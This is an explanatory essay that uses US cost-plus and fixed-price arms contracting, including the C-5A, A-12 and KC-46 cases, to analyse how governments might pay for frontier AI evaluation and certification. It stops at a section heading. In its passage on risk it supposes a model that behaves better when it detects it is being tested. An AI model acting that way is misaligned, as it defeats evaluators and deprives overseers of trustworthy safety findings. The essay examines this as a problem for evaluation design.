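# Cost-plus arms contracts as a model for paying AI developers and evaluators to certify frontier AI

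## What do arms contracts and paid AI safety tests have in common?

A cost-plus contract repays a supplier's allowable costs and adds a fee. During the Cold War the US government bought many of its major weapon systems on these terms, because nobody could predict what a new missile or bomber would cost. The contractors knew more than the officials buying the weapons about the likely cost and the chance that a design would work. Economists have studied the results since the early 1960s and found bids that proved far too low and contractors with little reason to economise.

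Governments now face a similar purchase. They want to know whether frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is safe enough to release and rely on. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines these as models no more than a year behind the state of the art. A few companies, the developers, build them. Finding out how a model behaves takes expert time, computing power and access that the developer controls, and somebody has to pay for it.

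In both arms contracts and paid AI safety tests, the buyer cannot easily judge what it is buying. Williamson (1967), in *The Economics of Defense Contracting*, explained why officials struggled to grade a weapons contractor even on cost. A contractor who ran over budget could point to rising wages, new technology, or changes that the armed services had ordered. These were easy to confirm, but hardly anyone could say how much of the overrun they explained. The government could not fall back on making the weapons itself, either. By the end of the 1950s, its own plants produced less than a tenth of US defence equipment, according to figures that Nicastro (2024), in *The U.S. Defense Industrial Base*, takes from the economists Merton Peck and Frederic Scherer.

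Outsiders assessing an AI model are in much the same position. According to Brundage and colleagues, public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a safety test, whether the result would hold in other settings, or whether someone softened or withheld a bad finding. The developer's staff can often answer these questions, but they work for a company with a product to launch.

### The vocabulary of arms buying

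A monopsony is a market with a single buyer. Beet farmers with only one sugar factory within hauling distance, for example, must take the factory's terms or plant something else. The White House's *Strengthening the United States’ Defense Industrial Base* (2026) applies the term to weapons, because the federal government also controls what arms companies may sell abroad and so is in effect their only source of demand. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Monopsony* (1973) stresses the government's power to dictate terms, though the association is the industry's lobby and has an interest in the question. Acquisition Talk's *Does the DOD have monopsony power in defense markets?* (2019) is more doubtful about that power, because foreign threats and domestic politics largely settle how much the Pentagon must buy, and suppliers still need a reason to produce it. Being the only customer therefore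 gives the Pentagon less control over price than the textbook case suggests.

The small number of suppliers in the usual picture dates from after the Cold War. Nicastro reports that the number of prime contractors, the companies that deal directly with the government, fell from 51 to 5 by the early 2000s. Cold War officials could often choose among several companies at the start of a programme, but had fewer options after signing a contract. *Market Power*, a set of University of Warwick lecture slides on the arms trade, describes contractors as few "ex post if not ex ante". Once the contract is signed, one company has the design, the tooling and the engineers, and replacing it would take years. This dependence is called lock-in.

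Cold War arms makers resembled AI developers more than today's arms makers do, in that more weapons spending went to firms that also had civilian customers. According to the White House, before the mergers of the 1990s these firms received roughly two-thirds of Pentagon spending on major weapons, while pure defence specialists received about 5 percent. The specialists' share is now 60 percent.

Under a fixed-price contract, the buyer pays an agreed sum whatever the work costs the supplier. If a homeowner accepts a quote of $20,000 for a new kitchen and the plumbing takes an extra week, the builder pays for that week. The Congressional Research Service's *Types of Federal Procurement Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agency that agrees to pay $100 million for cybersecurity software. A supplier who spends $90 million keeps $10 million, and one who spends more than $100 million takes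 a loss.

Under a cost-plus contract, the homeowner pays for the builder's hours and materials as the work proceeds, plus a fee, and so bears the cost of an extra week. US rules reserve this type of contract for work that officials cannot define or price well enough in advance, which includes most attempts to build something new. In an incentive contract, which falls between cost-plus and fixed-price, the buyer and supplier split any overrun or saving against a target cost. The supplier's share of an overrun is called the share ratio, which is 0 under cost plus a fixed fee and 1 under a fixed price.

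Cost-plus contracting is still widely used. The White House's *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (2026), an executive order of April 30, reported about $120 billion committed to cost-reimbursement consulting contracts in the 2024 fiscal year. The order made fixed prices the default for federal purchases. Contracts of any other type now need written approval from the head of the agency if they exceed $100 million at the Pentagon or $10 million at most civilian agencies. Research and development is exempt from that approval, and *Agency Implementation of Executive Order 14402* (Rhodes, Tenaglia and colleagues, 2026), which tells agencies how to apply the order, keeps the exemption. Much AI evaluation could plausibly count as research, so an agency could probably still buy it on a cost-plus basis.

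Buying in means bidding below expected cost to win a contract and recovering the loss later. A builder might quote low for a kitchen, knowing that the drawings leave out the rewiring, then charge a high price for the rewiring once the old kitchen has been torn out. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *3.501-1 Definition* (2026) lists two ways for a contractor to recover the loss: unnecessary or overpriced changes after award, and follow-on contracts at inflated prices. Both depend on lock-in, because a builder who quoted low would lose money if the homeowner could switch builders halfway through at no cost.

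Gold-plating means adding features or performance whose cost exceeds their value to the user. The buyer can cause it too. The Stimson Center's *‘Goldplating’ — Not Speed — is the Real Problem in Weapons Acquisition* says that military leaders and their allies in industry pack as many features as they can into every weapon, then wonder why the parts don't work together. Gold-plating and buying in can both contribute to the same overrun. The Congressional Research Service (2008) considered whether Congress should cancel programmes whose costs pass a set limit, and said such a rule might curb both inflated requirements and lowball estimates.

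### Evaluation, red-teaming and certification

People in AI use terms such as "evaluation" and "verification" loosely, but a contract for one does not cover the others. Brundage and colleagues define evaluation broadly, as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses a model, a system built on it, or the organisation that runs it. This includes counting how often a model gives usable help with a cyberattack and reviewing how well the company guards the model against theft. They use "verification" more narrowly, to mean checking a particular claim, such as a developer's statement about how much computing power it used in training.

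In red-teaming, testers try to make a system fail or do harm. If they get a model to produce instructions for a weapon, they have shown that the weakness exists, but if their attempts don't succeed, they have shown only that they did not find a weakness with the time and access they had. A buyer who paid a lot for a report with no findings can easily mistake it for proof of safety.

Certification is a formal statement that a system or company meets a stated requirement, and others rely on it. With a car, measuring the braking distance is evaluation, having a driver try to make it skid is red-teaming, and issuing the roadworthiness sticker is certification. Unlike the other two, certification requires a decision about how good is good enough. The sticker is also seen by people who will never see the measurements.

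An agency can pay for a month of red-teaming regardless of what the testers find. If it instead pays on delivery of a certificate, it is paying for a favorable result, unless the contract is carefully written to prevent this.

Nobody can yet certify frontier AI with much assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of frontier developers. These audits combine verification and evaluation and draw on non-public information. They place the best current practice at the lowest level, where the auditor still relies heavily on what the company chooses to provide. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, which they consider neither technically nor organisationally feasible for now. They also warn that a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the system, and they want audit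 findings to lapse when the underlying facts change.

### Who pays whom

"Paying for AI certification" can describe three quite different deals, and the arms comparison suits them unequally.

Under paid self-certification, the government would pay a developer to test and certify its own model. The developer is best placed to find a problem because it has the model, the training records and the engineers who understand them, but it also has the most to lose by finding one. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure inside companies on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a launch date. They also point to the poor record in other industries of firms "grading their own homework".

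The government might instead hire an outside evaluator, which can be called government-paid evaluation. The evaluator has no direct stake in the model's release, but it knows less about the model than the developer does and sees only what the developer lets it see. In most outside tests today, the evaluator can send the model questions and read the answers but cannot examine its inner workings. Officials also face the new problem of judging how hard the evaluator tried.

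The remaining deal is developer-paid evaluation, in which the developer chooses and pays an outside evaluator under a scheme that the government sets up, for instance by licensing evaluators or writing the criteria. Economists call this arrangement issuer-pays, meaning that the party being evaluated pays the evaluator. A house survey commissioned by the seller works the same way, and a sensible buyer takes that into account. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and want standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

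Paying developers to certify their own models is the form of paid AI safety testing most like an arms contract. One government pays, and the supplier both makes the product and knows its faults. The government is also almost completely locked in to that supplier, because no rival can certify the inside of a model without its developer's cooperation. But the Pentagon took delivery of the missile and had to use it, while a government that buys only a certificate gets a statement about a product the developer sells mainly to others. The resemblance is stronger when an agency also buys the model for its own use.

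In government-paid evaluation, the government is still the buyer and could well pay on cost-plus terms, but the developer and the evaluator are separate parties. Lessons from arms contracts about padded hours and unmeasurable effort should still apply. Lessons about manufacturers hiding flaws in their own designs apply only in part, because the developer, which may have flaws to hide, has no contract with the government. Developer-paid evaluation least resembles an arms contract, because no public money repays anyone's costs and the evaluator's customer is the company under test. Other markets where companies buy their own certificates probably offer a better precedent.

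### Two kinds of risk

Risk is a constant topic in both the arms literature and the AI literature. In the arms literature it mostly means cost risk, the chance that work will cost more than planned, while in the AI literature it mostly means safety risk, the chance that the product will do harm through accident or misuse.

The arms record is mainly about cost risk. The Congressional Research Service ranks contract types by how much of that risk the government and the contractor each carry. Peck and Scherer, whose 1962 study the White House still relies on, separated the internal uncertainty of developing and producing a new technology from the external uncertainty over whether the government would continue to need or fund it. In this work, technical failure matters largely because it raises costs or delays delivery. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, likewise criticizes the costliest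 weapon systems, on which the Pentagon plans to spend more than $2.4 trillion, for arriving late and costing too much. Weapons have also failed in use, sometimes badly, but economists studying arms contracts have mostly measured cost and delay.

In AI certification, unlike in arms contracts, a missed danger is a greater risk than a cost overrun. If a test comes in on budget but clears a model that then helps someone shut down a hospital's computers, the result is far worse than a test that costs twice its estimate, and it harms people who signed no contract. A missed danger is also harder to share by formula. Buyer and supplier can see an overrun in the accounts, argue over it and split it, but a danger that the testers missed stays hidden until something goes wrong, so there is no sum for a share ratio to divide when the job ends.

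The way a contract assigns cost risk can still affect how much safety risk the testers find. The Congressional Research Service observes that a fixed price makes the contractor bear cost overruns but may leave the government with the risk of late or inadequate work. Suppose an evaluator on a fixed price notices, in the last week of testing, signs that a model behaves better when it can tell it is being tested. Investigating might take another two months, at the evaluator's expense. Under cost-plus, the government would pay, so the evaluator could investigate. But it could also pursue a dozen much less important leads, and the officials reading its invoices would have trouble telling which work was worthwhile.

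## Why did governments repay arms makers' costs, and what did that do to effort?

The US government adopted the cost-plus contract from the building trades. By the 1890s American builders often charged for labour and materials plus a percentage, commonly 10 percent, as profit. *Cost-Plus-Percentage-of-Costs in Government Contracts* (Roser 1984), a law thesis by an Air Force lawyer, describes courts already arguing over what a builder could count as a cost. In 1899 a New Jersey court refused to let one builder bill for a partner who had only supervised.

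During the First World War, this custom became a national purchasing method. The armed services wanted aircraft, large guns, ships and optical glass, often from firms that had never made them, while wages and material prices fluctuated. Many firms refused to quote a lump sum, and those that did often added a huge margin to cover the risks. If the government repaid costs and added a percentage, a firm could start before the drawings were finished. Supporters also argued that officials could now choose a builder on its record, whereas competitive bidding might give the job to a firm that had taken a gamble and quoted too low. War production rose quickly, though Roser considers the cost excessive.

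A percentage fee pays a supplier more when its costs rise. At 10 percent, a supplier who lets a $1 million job run to $1.5 million raises its fee from $100,000 to $150,000. In July 1917, within months of the US entering the war, delegates from the War, Navy and Commerce departments and two other bodies concluded that such a fee set the contractor's interests against the government's, and that checking the bills would be a heavy burden. Congress banned percentage fees in May 1918, but only for government housing. Between the wars it considered about 200 bills and resolutions on war profits, and the financier Bernard Baruch urged a permanent ban in 1931, but Congress did not pass a general ban until 1940, during rearmament. The 1940 laws let the War Department repay costs and add a fixed fee instead, of up to 6 or 7 percent of the estimated cost. Congress made the ban permanent in the Armed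 Services Procurement Act of 1947.

The ban is a single sentence, and agencies and contractors kept testing its limits. In one case Roser recounts, the US foreign aid agency hired firms to maintain aircraft for Burma's anti-narcotics programme. It paid them a "management fee" of $250 in a month with up to $5,000 of reimbursable costs, $750 in a month with up to $10,000, and so on. The agency called these fixed fees for different levels of effort, but GAO called them a disguised percentage fee. Under GAO's test, an arrangement breaks the law only if the parties set a rate in advance, the rate applies to actual costs, the total fee is unknown at signing, and that total grows as costs grow.

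The law allows some poor bargains, because a buyer can reward a supplier for a higher price as long as the two sides settle the price first. In *Muschany v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court considered a broker who bought up land for a munitions plant on a 5 percent commission, and so earned more when the government paid more. The majority found this lawful because the government knew the price of each parcel before accepting it.

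### The fixed fee and its cap

The current caps have the same gap. For military purchases, the U.S. Code's *Cost contracts* (2021) limits a fixed fee to 15 percent of estimated cost for experimental, developmental or research work, and to 10 percent for most other work. The equivalent civilian law, the U.S. Code's *Cost contracts* (2011), sets the same limits and specifies that the 10 percent limit is based on the cost the agency head estimates when entering the contract.

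The cap on the fee is based on the estimated cost, so an overrun does not raise the fee. A research project estimated at $100 million can carry a fee of at most $15 million, and the supplier earns no more if the project ends up costing $200 million. But a supplier who persuades officials beforehand that the job will cost $120 million raises the cap to $18 million, though a supplier competing for the job also wants its estimate to look low. Officials can also raise the fee later if they change the scope of the work, so a supplier on a fixed fee still has a reason to welcome changes.

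Williamson attributes the spread of the fixed fee during the Cold War to uncertainty combined with the size of the projects. A firm with dozens of small, risky jobs can expect good luck on some to offset bad luck on others, but a firm building one missile system can go bankrupt on it. The armed services could have offered profits large enough to make that risk attractive, but Congress and the press attacked them whenever a contractor made a very large profit. A fixed fee protected the firm from bankruptcy and also spared officials this criticism. In 1961 contracts of this type made up 38 percent of Pentagon awards.

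### One job under four contracts

Suppose the two sides agree on a target cost of $100 million and a target fee of $8 million. The table compares what happens if the job costs $130 million and if it costs $90 million. In the incentive contract, the supplier bears 20 percent of an overrun and keeps 20 percent of a saving.

| Contract | Government pays if cost is 130 | Supplier's profit | Government pays if cost is 90 | Supplier's profit |
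|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% of actual cost (banned) | 140.4 | 10.4 | 97.2 | 7.2 |
| Fixed fee | 138 | 8 | 98 | 8 |
| Incentive, 20% share | 132 | 2 | 100 | 10 |
| Fixed price | 108 | −22 | 108 | 18 |

In all four rows, profit equals the target fee plus s × (target cost − actual cost), where s is the share ratio (0 for a fixed fee, 1 for a fixed price). For the percentage fee, s = −0.08, so the supplier gains 8 cents from every extra dollar it spends. Replacing the percentage with a fixed fee therefore stopped rewarding suppliers for waste, but it didn't give them a reason to cut costs.

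Incentive contracts usually set a minimum and a maximum fee, and cost sharing stops once the fee reaches either limit. If the minimum in this example is zero, the supplier's fee falls to zero when the cost reaches 140. The government pays every further dollar, so the supplier has no incentive to control costs beyond that point, which affects the projects with the largest overruns.

Under a fixed price of 108, the government still pays 108 if the work costs 130, and the firm loses 22. A firm that expects such a loss will ask for a higher price or not bid. *An Economic Analysis on Risk Sharing, Incentivization, and Defense Procurement Contract Design* (Miller and Clift, 2025) reports that Boeing has stopped bidding for fixed-price development work after heavy losses, including $7 billion on the KC-46 refuelling aircraft. The electronics maker L3Harris has also turned down such work.

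### How much of an overrun should the supplier bear?

A short model shows what the buyer gives up either way. Let a be what the job would cost if the supplier made no special effort to economise. Effort of amount e takes e off the bill, and luck moves the bill up or down:

C = a − e + noise

The noise averages zero and has variance v, which measures how widely the cost could scatter around its expected value. Effort means everything the supplier does to save money that it cannot charge for, such as chasing late parts, arguing with its own engineers, or laying off people it would rather keep. This effort costs the supplier e²/2k, and the square makes each further saving harder to find than the one before. k measures how easily savings come, so it is high in a factory full of obvious waste and low in one that already runs efficiently.

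The supplier bears a share s of the cost. One more dollar of savings therefore earns it s dollars, and costs it e/k in extra trouble. It keeps economising until the two are equal, which gives

e = ks

The government cannot see e, so it can't order more of it and can only choose s. Under a fixed fee, s is zero and so is effort. Harmon and Arnold (2013), in *Choice of Contract Type and Other Policy Initiatives for Reducing Contract Prices*, a study for the Pentagon, likewise write that a supplier on a fixed fee has no incentive to do more than the minimum its specification requires. Under a fixed price, e rises to k. Under the old percentage fee, e is negative, meaning the supplier would work to push costs up.

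If effort were all that mattered, s should always be 1. But a larger share also exposes the supplier to more luck. Its profit then has a variance of s²v, and a supplier that dislikes risk wants to be paid for carrying it. In the standard version of the model the required payment is r·s²·v/2, where r measures how strongly the supplier dislikes risk. The government has to cover this payment in the price, along with the supplier's trouble. Williamson notes that the government can bear risk more easily than a contractor can, and the model takes this to the limit by letting it bear risk for nothing. The net gain from giving the supplier a share s is then

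ks − ks²/2 − r·s²·v/2

The terms are the money saved, the supplier's trouble in saving it, and the price of the risk. A slightly larger share adds k − ks − r·s·v to the gain. Setting that to zero gives the best share:

s = 1/(1 + r·v/k)

If the cost is certain (v = 0) or the supplier doesn't mind risk (r = 0), the formula gives s = 1, a fixed price. As the cost becomes harder to predict or the supplier more averse to risk, s falls towards zero and the contract approaches cost plus a fixed fee. A higher k raises s because there is more waste to cut, and so more to gain from giving the supplier a reason to cut it.

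If k = 20, a supplier on a fixed price would save $20 million. If r = 0.05 and costs typically differ from expectations by about $20 million (v = 400), then r·v/k = 1 and the best share is one half. At that share, the supplier saves $10 million, and trouble and risk cost $2.5 million each, leaving a net gain of $5 million. A fixed price would save twice as much, but trouble and risk would cost $10 million each, leaving the government no better off than under a fixed fee. The best share would be about 94 percent if costs typically differed from expectations by only $5 million, and 20 percent if they differed by $40 million.

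These results depend on strong simplifications. The model assumes that the same fraction applies to every dollar shared, but Harmon and Arnold cite work by the economist William Rogerson showing that the ideal payment is generally a more complicated function of cost. The model also includes only money, so if a supplier with a large share saves by designing better or by testing less, the formula treats both as effort.

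### Incentive contracts in the 1960s

Frederic Scherer studied how contractors responded to such incentives in *The Weapons Acquisition Process: Economic Incentives* (1964). His findings, on which Williamson relies heavily, suggest that profit on the current contract was often a weak incentive because contractors were also thinking about the next one. They kept engineers, technicians and skilled workers whom the current job didn't need, did work themselves that specialist suppliers could have done more efficiently, and bought equipment that had little to do with the weapon they were building. This made them look more capable when they competed for the next contract.

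The government rewarded contractors for building up their engineering staffs. According to figures Williamson cites, in 1964 the Air Force used differences in contractors' capabilities to justify skipping competitive bidding on 95 percent of its new purchases of complete weapons. He argues that a firm keeps hiring until the present and future benefit of one more engineer equals what that engineer costs it today. Under a fixed fee, an engineer costs the firm nothing because the government repays the salary. If the firm instead bears 20 percent of costs, it pays 20 cents of each dollar of salary, so an engineer expected to bring in 25 cents of future profit per dollar is still worth employing. A share that looks reasonable in a model of a single contract can therefore be far too small to discourage excess hiring.

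Scherer found that officials sometimes held back from pressing for lower development costs because they wanted to stay on good terms with contractors, expecting a friendly contractor to do a quicker and better job. Williamson adds that uncertainty about what a weapon should have cost suited both the armed services and the firms, because Congress then looked at profits, salaries and travel bills, which were all tightly controlled.

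The Pentagon then moved to incentive contracts on a large scale, and the fixed-fee share of awards fell to 9.5 percent by 1965. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara reported savings of at least 10 cents on every dollar moved away from fixed fees. Williamson was suspicious of how steady that figure was. The department claimed savings of $436 million on $4.3 billion in 1963, $616 million on $6.2 billion in 1964 and $658 million on $6.6 billion in 1965, or about 10 percent each year, but gave no detailed basis for the estimate.

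He also explained how savings could appear without any work getting cheaper. A supplier on a fixed fee loses little by agreeing to a low target cost, which helps to get the programme approved. A supplier that has to pay part of any overrun will hold out for a higher target. For example, a job might cost 115 under either contract. With a fixed fee of 8 and a target of 100, the government pays 123 and records an overrun of 15. With the same target fee, a target of 120 and a 20 percent supplier share of overruns and savings, the government records a saving of 5 but pays 124, including a bonus of 1 to the supplier.

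Williamson didn't show that this explained all of the reported savings, and he thought only a very sophisticated statistical study could measure the true effect. Even so, his argument makes comparing overruns under the two kinds of contract nearly worthless unless someone also checks how the parties set the targets.

### When the supplier knows its own costs better

The formula for the best share assumes that both sides know a, the cost of the job without special effort, but the supplier usually has a much better idea of it. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modelled this case in 1986, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014) explains. In their model, the government sees the final cost but can't tell whether a low cost reflects hard work or an easy job. A firm with an easy job can pass it off as a hard one, take a generous price and make little effort.

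Laffont and Tirole's answer is to offer a menu of contracts and let the firm choose (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences 2014, summary for the public). Suppose the job would cost an efficient firm 100 without special effort and an inefficient firm 120, and the government thinks the two are equally likely. Suppose also that k is still 20 and there are no fees or luck. On a fixed price, either firm would cut its costs by 20, and the effort would be as bad for the firm as losing 10. The efficient firm therefore needs a price of at least 90, and the inefficient firm at least 110.

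If the government offers only a fixed price, it must offer 110 to be sure of getting the work done, and an efficient firm makes a profit of 20. If it offers only to repay costs, neither firm economises, and it pays 100 or 120, which again averages 110. The government can instead let the firm choose between a fixed price of 91 and repayment of its costs. The efficient firm takes the fixed price, which earns it a profit of 1. The inefficient firm would lose 19 at that price, so it takes repayment. The government then pays 91 or 120, an average of 105.5, and learns from the firm's choice whether it is efficient.

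Despite the saving, the inefficient firm still makes no effort to cut its costs. The government could reward it for economising, but an efficient firm could then pretend to be inefficient and collect the reward more easily. To prevent this, the government would have to raise the fixed price. Laffont and Tirole (1988) describe this as a trade-off between learning the firm's costs and getting it to produce efficiently. The full model has many types of firm, and the menu offers a range of contracts. Under each contract the firm pays a constant share of any overrun, and the most efficient firms choose the largest shares.

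There is some evidence that firms profit from knowing more than the buyer. Harmon and Arnold found that the Pentagon negotiated lower fees on services than on goods, yet large service companies had profit margins similar to those of the big weapons makers. One explanation they give is that service work is hard to specify and measure, so the firm can keep the difference between what officials think it costs and what it really costs, especially under a fixed price.

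Menus are harder to use over a series of contracts. An efficient firm that accepts the lower price reveals that it can work cheaply, so it can expect a tougher offer next time. Economists call this ratcheting, and it gives the firm a reason to hide its efficiency from the start. Laffont and Tirole studied this problem in their 1988 paper because governments and suppliers usually deal with each other repeatedly. Miller and Clift have nevertheless proposed a kind of menu for weapons development, in which the supplier's stated target cost determines its target profit and its share of any overrun. They tested the idea with mathematical modelling and simulation, and left a trial on a real weapons programme to future research.

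### When the work will change

A menu of contracts helps if the supplier knows what the job will cost. Often neither side knows, because neither can yet tell what the job will involve. *Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (Bajari and Tadelis, 2001) builds its theory around this problem, starting from private construction in the United States.

Suppose an air force orders a radar at a fixed price and learns halfway through that an enemy has a new way of jamming it. The design has to change, and only the supplier can change it without starting again, so the supplier can ask a high price. The two sides may then spend months arguing over which later costs the change caused. Under a cost-plus contract, the supplier does the extra work and bills for it.

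The buyer can avoid some of these arguments by paying for fuller plans at the start. Complete drawings for a warehouse are cheap, so a fixed price makes sense. For something complex, planning for every possibility costs more than it saves. Bajari and Tadelis conclude that cost-plus is better for complex projects, even though it gives the supplier less reason to economise. In an earlier version of the paper (1999), they also favoured cost-plus where finishing quickly matters more, much as the War Department had in 1917.

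Their theory may also help explain why buyers so often choose a simple fixed-price or cost-plus contract over something in between. An incentive contract needs a target cost, and every change to the work gives the parties a reason to renegotiate it. The buyer can end up bargaining almost as much as under a fixed price, while the contractor has less incentive to keep costs down.

Changing course can be expensive even in routine work. In *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis estimated from highway paving bids that the costs of adapting to changes averaged about 10 percent of the winning bid. The distortions from private information and local market power, which most of the theory of contract design tries to correct, were much smaller. Paving is far better understood than missile design, so changes probably cost more in weapons development. But competition is also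 stiffer for paving jobs than for missiles, so the comparison with market power may not carry over.

In weapons buying, these arguments favour different contracts at different stages. Harmon and Arnold recommend fixed prices for producing a weapon whose design is settled, because the supplier then keeps everything it saves. They see a stronger case for repaying costs when the parties can't specify in advance everything that might matter. But when costs are repaid, an official can easily add a feature without renegotiating the price, and so has less reason to ask whether it is worth having.

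## Why did arms makers understate cost and risk, and who paid the difference?

Competition for a US weapon usually ends long before the government has paid most of the bill. *Can Profit Policy and Contract Incentives Improve Defense Contract Outcomes?* (Arnold, McNicol and Fasana, 2009) describes the usual sequence. Two or more firms develop rival concepts, and the government generally repays their costs. Officials then pick one firm to finish the design and build prototypes. If the design succeeds, that firm makes the weapon in yearly batches for 10 to 15 years or more, and may also win contracts for upgrades, overhauls and exports. Profits are comparatively large in production, and a firm that loses the development contest gets none of them, so bidders have good reason to bid less for development than they expect to spend.

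Once the government has chosen a contractor, it depends on that firm. Wang and San Miguel (2011), in *Unintended Consequences of Advocating Use of Fixed-Price Contracts in Defense Acquisition Practice*, describe a market with one buyer and one seller. They cite figures showing that single-source contracts rose from 76 percent of spending on major weapon programmes in 2004 to 87 percent in 2008. They don't expect this to change soon. They also aren't sure it should, because a firm whose equipment is useful to only one customer takes a large risk and needs a decent return.

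The winner can now use contract changes and follow-on work to recover what it gave up to win. No rival bids on the changes, and when the next batch of aircraft is due, the winner negotiates from cost records it knows far better than the officials do.

Whether a low bid counts as buying in under the Federal Acquisition Regulation depends on what the bidder expects. A firm that sincerely believes its low figure is not buying in, even if the overrun is large. In 2025, AI companies offered US agencies their chatbots for a dollar or less, arguably selling at a loss to attract customers. Such pricing is buying in only if the firm plans to recover the loss in one of these ways.

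### What a low bid costs the bidder

How much a firm loses by understating its costs depends on the type of contract. Suppose a firm expects development to cost $130 million but states $100 million, and its contract pays a fixed fee of 8 percent of the stated cost. The firm gets $8 million instead of the $10.4 million that an honest estimate would have brought. It loses only $2.4 million in fees for understating the cost by $30 million, and the government pays the whole overrun.

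If the firm also bears a share s of any overrun, understating the cost by an amount d reduces its profit by

(f + s) × d

where f is the fee as a fraction of the stated cost. With a 20 percent share, the firm gives up $8.4 million. Under a fixed price it gives up $32.4 million and ends with a loss of $22 million on development.

That loss is worth taking if the firm expects a larger profit from later production. Suppose the firm can win the contest with the low figure but not with an honest one. If it expects to make $20 million on production, buying in is profitable under a fixed fee or a 20 percent share, but not under a fixed price. If it expects $50 million, buying in is profitable under all three, so a fixed price discourages the practice but doesn't prevent it.

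The government does not necessarily lose overall, because several firms that expect high production profits may bid most of them away to win development. Arnold and colleagues see some merit in this, since the prospect of those profits encourages firms to offer their best design. But it also weakens the incentive to design something cheap to make, because lower production costs tend to mean lower production profits. A low bid also misleads the people deciding what to buy. A government that thinks a missile will cost $100 million may reject a good alternative at $115 million, then spend $130 million on the missile.

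Under *FAR Overhaul*, the rewritten US procurement regulation, officials must act to stop a firm from recouping a buy-in loss through the pricing of changes or of follow-on contracts whose costs they analyse. They should also seek a price covering as much of the whole programme as practical, for instance by having firms quote for several years' production at once. In the 1960s the US Air Force applied this idea almost as fully as possible.

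### The C-5A: one price for everything

The C-5A was a transport aircraft large enough to fly tanks across an ocean. Robert Charles, an assistant secretary of the Air Force, wanted firms to compete once for the entire job, while the government could still choose between them. Under this approach, which he called total package procurement, the winner would commit to a price for development, production and some of the support before building any aircraft. Boeing, Douglas and Lockheed bid, and Lockheed won in 1965 with the lowest price, about $1.9 billion for 115 aircraft. Boeing had asked for roughly $400 million more, and the Air Force's evaluators had preferred its design.

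The contract divided the aircraft into a first run of 58, including five for testing, and an optional second run of 57. Nobody could be sure of costs so far ahead, so the Air Force agreed to a repricing clause to protect the firm from a ruinous mistake. If the first run cost much more than planned, a formula would raise the price of the second. Beyond a certain overrun, the price would rise more than in proportion to the extra cost. A firm far over budget on the first run could therefore gain from spending more, provided that the Air Force then ordered the second.

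Lockheed's costs soon rose. The aircraft was too heavy, removing the extra weight was expensive, and wages and material prices climbed quickly during the Vietnam War. In November 1968 Ernest Fitzgerald, a cost analyst for the Air Force, told a congressional subcommittee that the programme could run about $2 billion over its estimate, which had been a little over $3 billion including engines and other items outside Lockheed's contract. The Air Force abolished his job the following year. In January 1969 it ordered part of the second run, which triggered the repricing clause, but it later cut the planned fleet to 81 aircraft.

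Lockheed and the Air Force disagreed about how much the firm was owed. In March 1970 Lockheed told the Pentagon that it could not continue without interim money. The 1971 settlement turned a contract meant to hold Lockheed to one price into a cost-reimbursement contract. Lockheed accepted a loss of $200 million, and the government repaid the remaining costs without a fee.

Congress rescued Lockheed in August 1971 by guaranteeing up to $250 million in bank loans, which the Senate approved by one vote. The immediate cause was Lockheed's L-1011 airliner, whose engine maker, Rolls-Royce, had gone bankrupt, but losses on the C-5A and other military work had left Lockheed with little money to absorb the loss. Lockheed repaid the loans, so the guarantee cost taxpayers nothing. But taxpayers did pay most of the C-5A overrun, for a fleet about 30 percent smaller than planned. In the 1980s they also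 paid more than $1 billion for new wings, because the original wings had been lightened and wore out far too early.

It is hard to tell how much of this was buying in. Lockheed bid low and had a clause that could let it recover its losses, which fits the definition, but it could not have foreseen all the inflation, and any bidder would have struggled with such a large aircraft. The settlement is more revealing than the bid because it shows that the Air Force could not enforce the price. By 1970 the Air Force had no other source for the aircraft and did not want a major contractor to fail.

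### Two suppliers that paid

The Pentagon tried fixed-price development again in the 1980s. In 1988 the Navy gave General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas a contract, with a price ceiling of about $4.8 billion, to develop the A-12, a stealthy attack aircraft for carriers. A rival team led by Northrop had declined to make a final offer. The two firms soon fell well behind schedule, faced costs far above the ceiling, and asked for relief. This time the government refused. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney cancelled the A-12 in January 1991, after the Navy had paid about $2.7 billion and received no aircraft.

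The firms each wrote off hundreds of millions of dollars, then fought the government in court for more than two decades over whether they had defaulted. In 2014 General Dynamics and Boeing, which had bought McDonnell Douglas, settled by providing aircraft and credits worth about $400 million. Enforcing the ceiling limited what the Navy paid, but the Navy still lost most of its money and received none of the aircraft it had ordered.

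Arnold and colleagues found many fewer fixed-price development contracts in their sample after the 1980s, and none from the 2000s. In 2011, the Air Force chose Boeing to turn its 767 airliner into the KC-46 refuelling tanker. Boeing had clearly undercut Airbus's parent company and accepted a ceiling of about $4.9 billion on development. Within months, it forecast that development would cost more than the ceiling. Such an early forecast is unusually good evidence that a bidder knew its price was low, especially as Boeing could expect to build 179 aircraft.

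If Boeing was buying in, it badly misjudged the contract, on which it lost $7 billion. *Maintaining a Healthy U.S. Defense Industrial Base* (Besser, 2025) says that Boeing also lost heavily on the replacement for Air Force One, and that Northrop Grumman has reported losses of a billion dollars or more on a fixed-price contract for early production. As such losses drive firms away from fixed-price development, the government has even fewer firms to choose from for the next contract.

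The Air Force also got the tanker late and with faults. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), Boeing still had not delivered all the aircraft, refuelling pods and spare engines in the Air Force's initial requirement. A redesign of the cameras and screens that operators use to guide the refuelling boom had been delayed by another year. With the original system, operators may have trouble judging depth and could scratch a stealth aircraft. By January 2026 the Air Force had received 101 of the 173 tankers it had ordered, and it will have to send many back for new parts. Its officials argue that accepting aircraft while Boeing fixes the faults is the fastest and cheapest way to get a fully working fleet.

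In June 2025 the Air Force made plans to buy up to 75 more tankers from Boeing. Boeing may recover some of its losses, depending on the price of those aircraft. The Air Force can fine Boeing, sue it or wait, but it can't easily buy the same tanker from another company.

### Why officials also wanted low estimates

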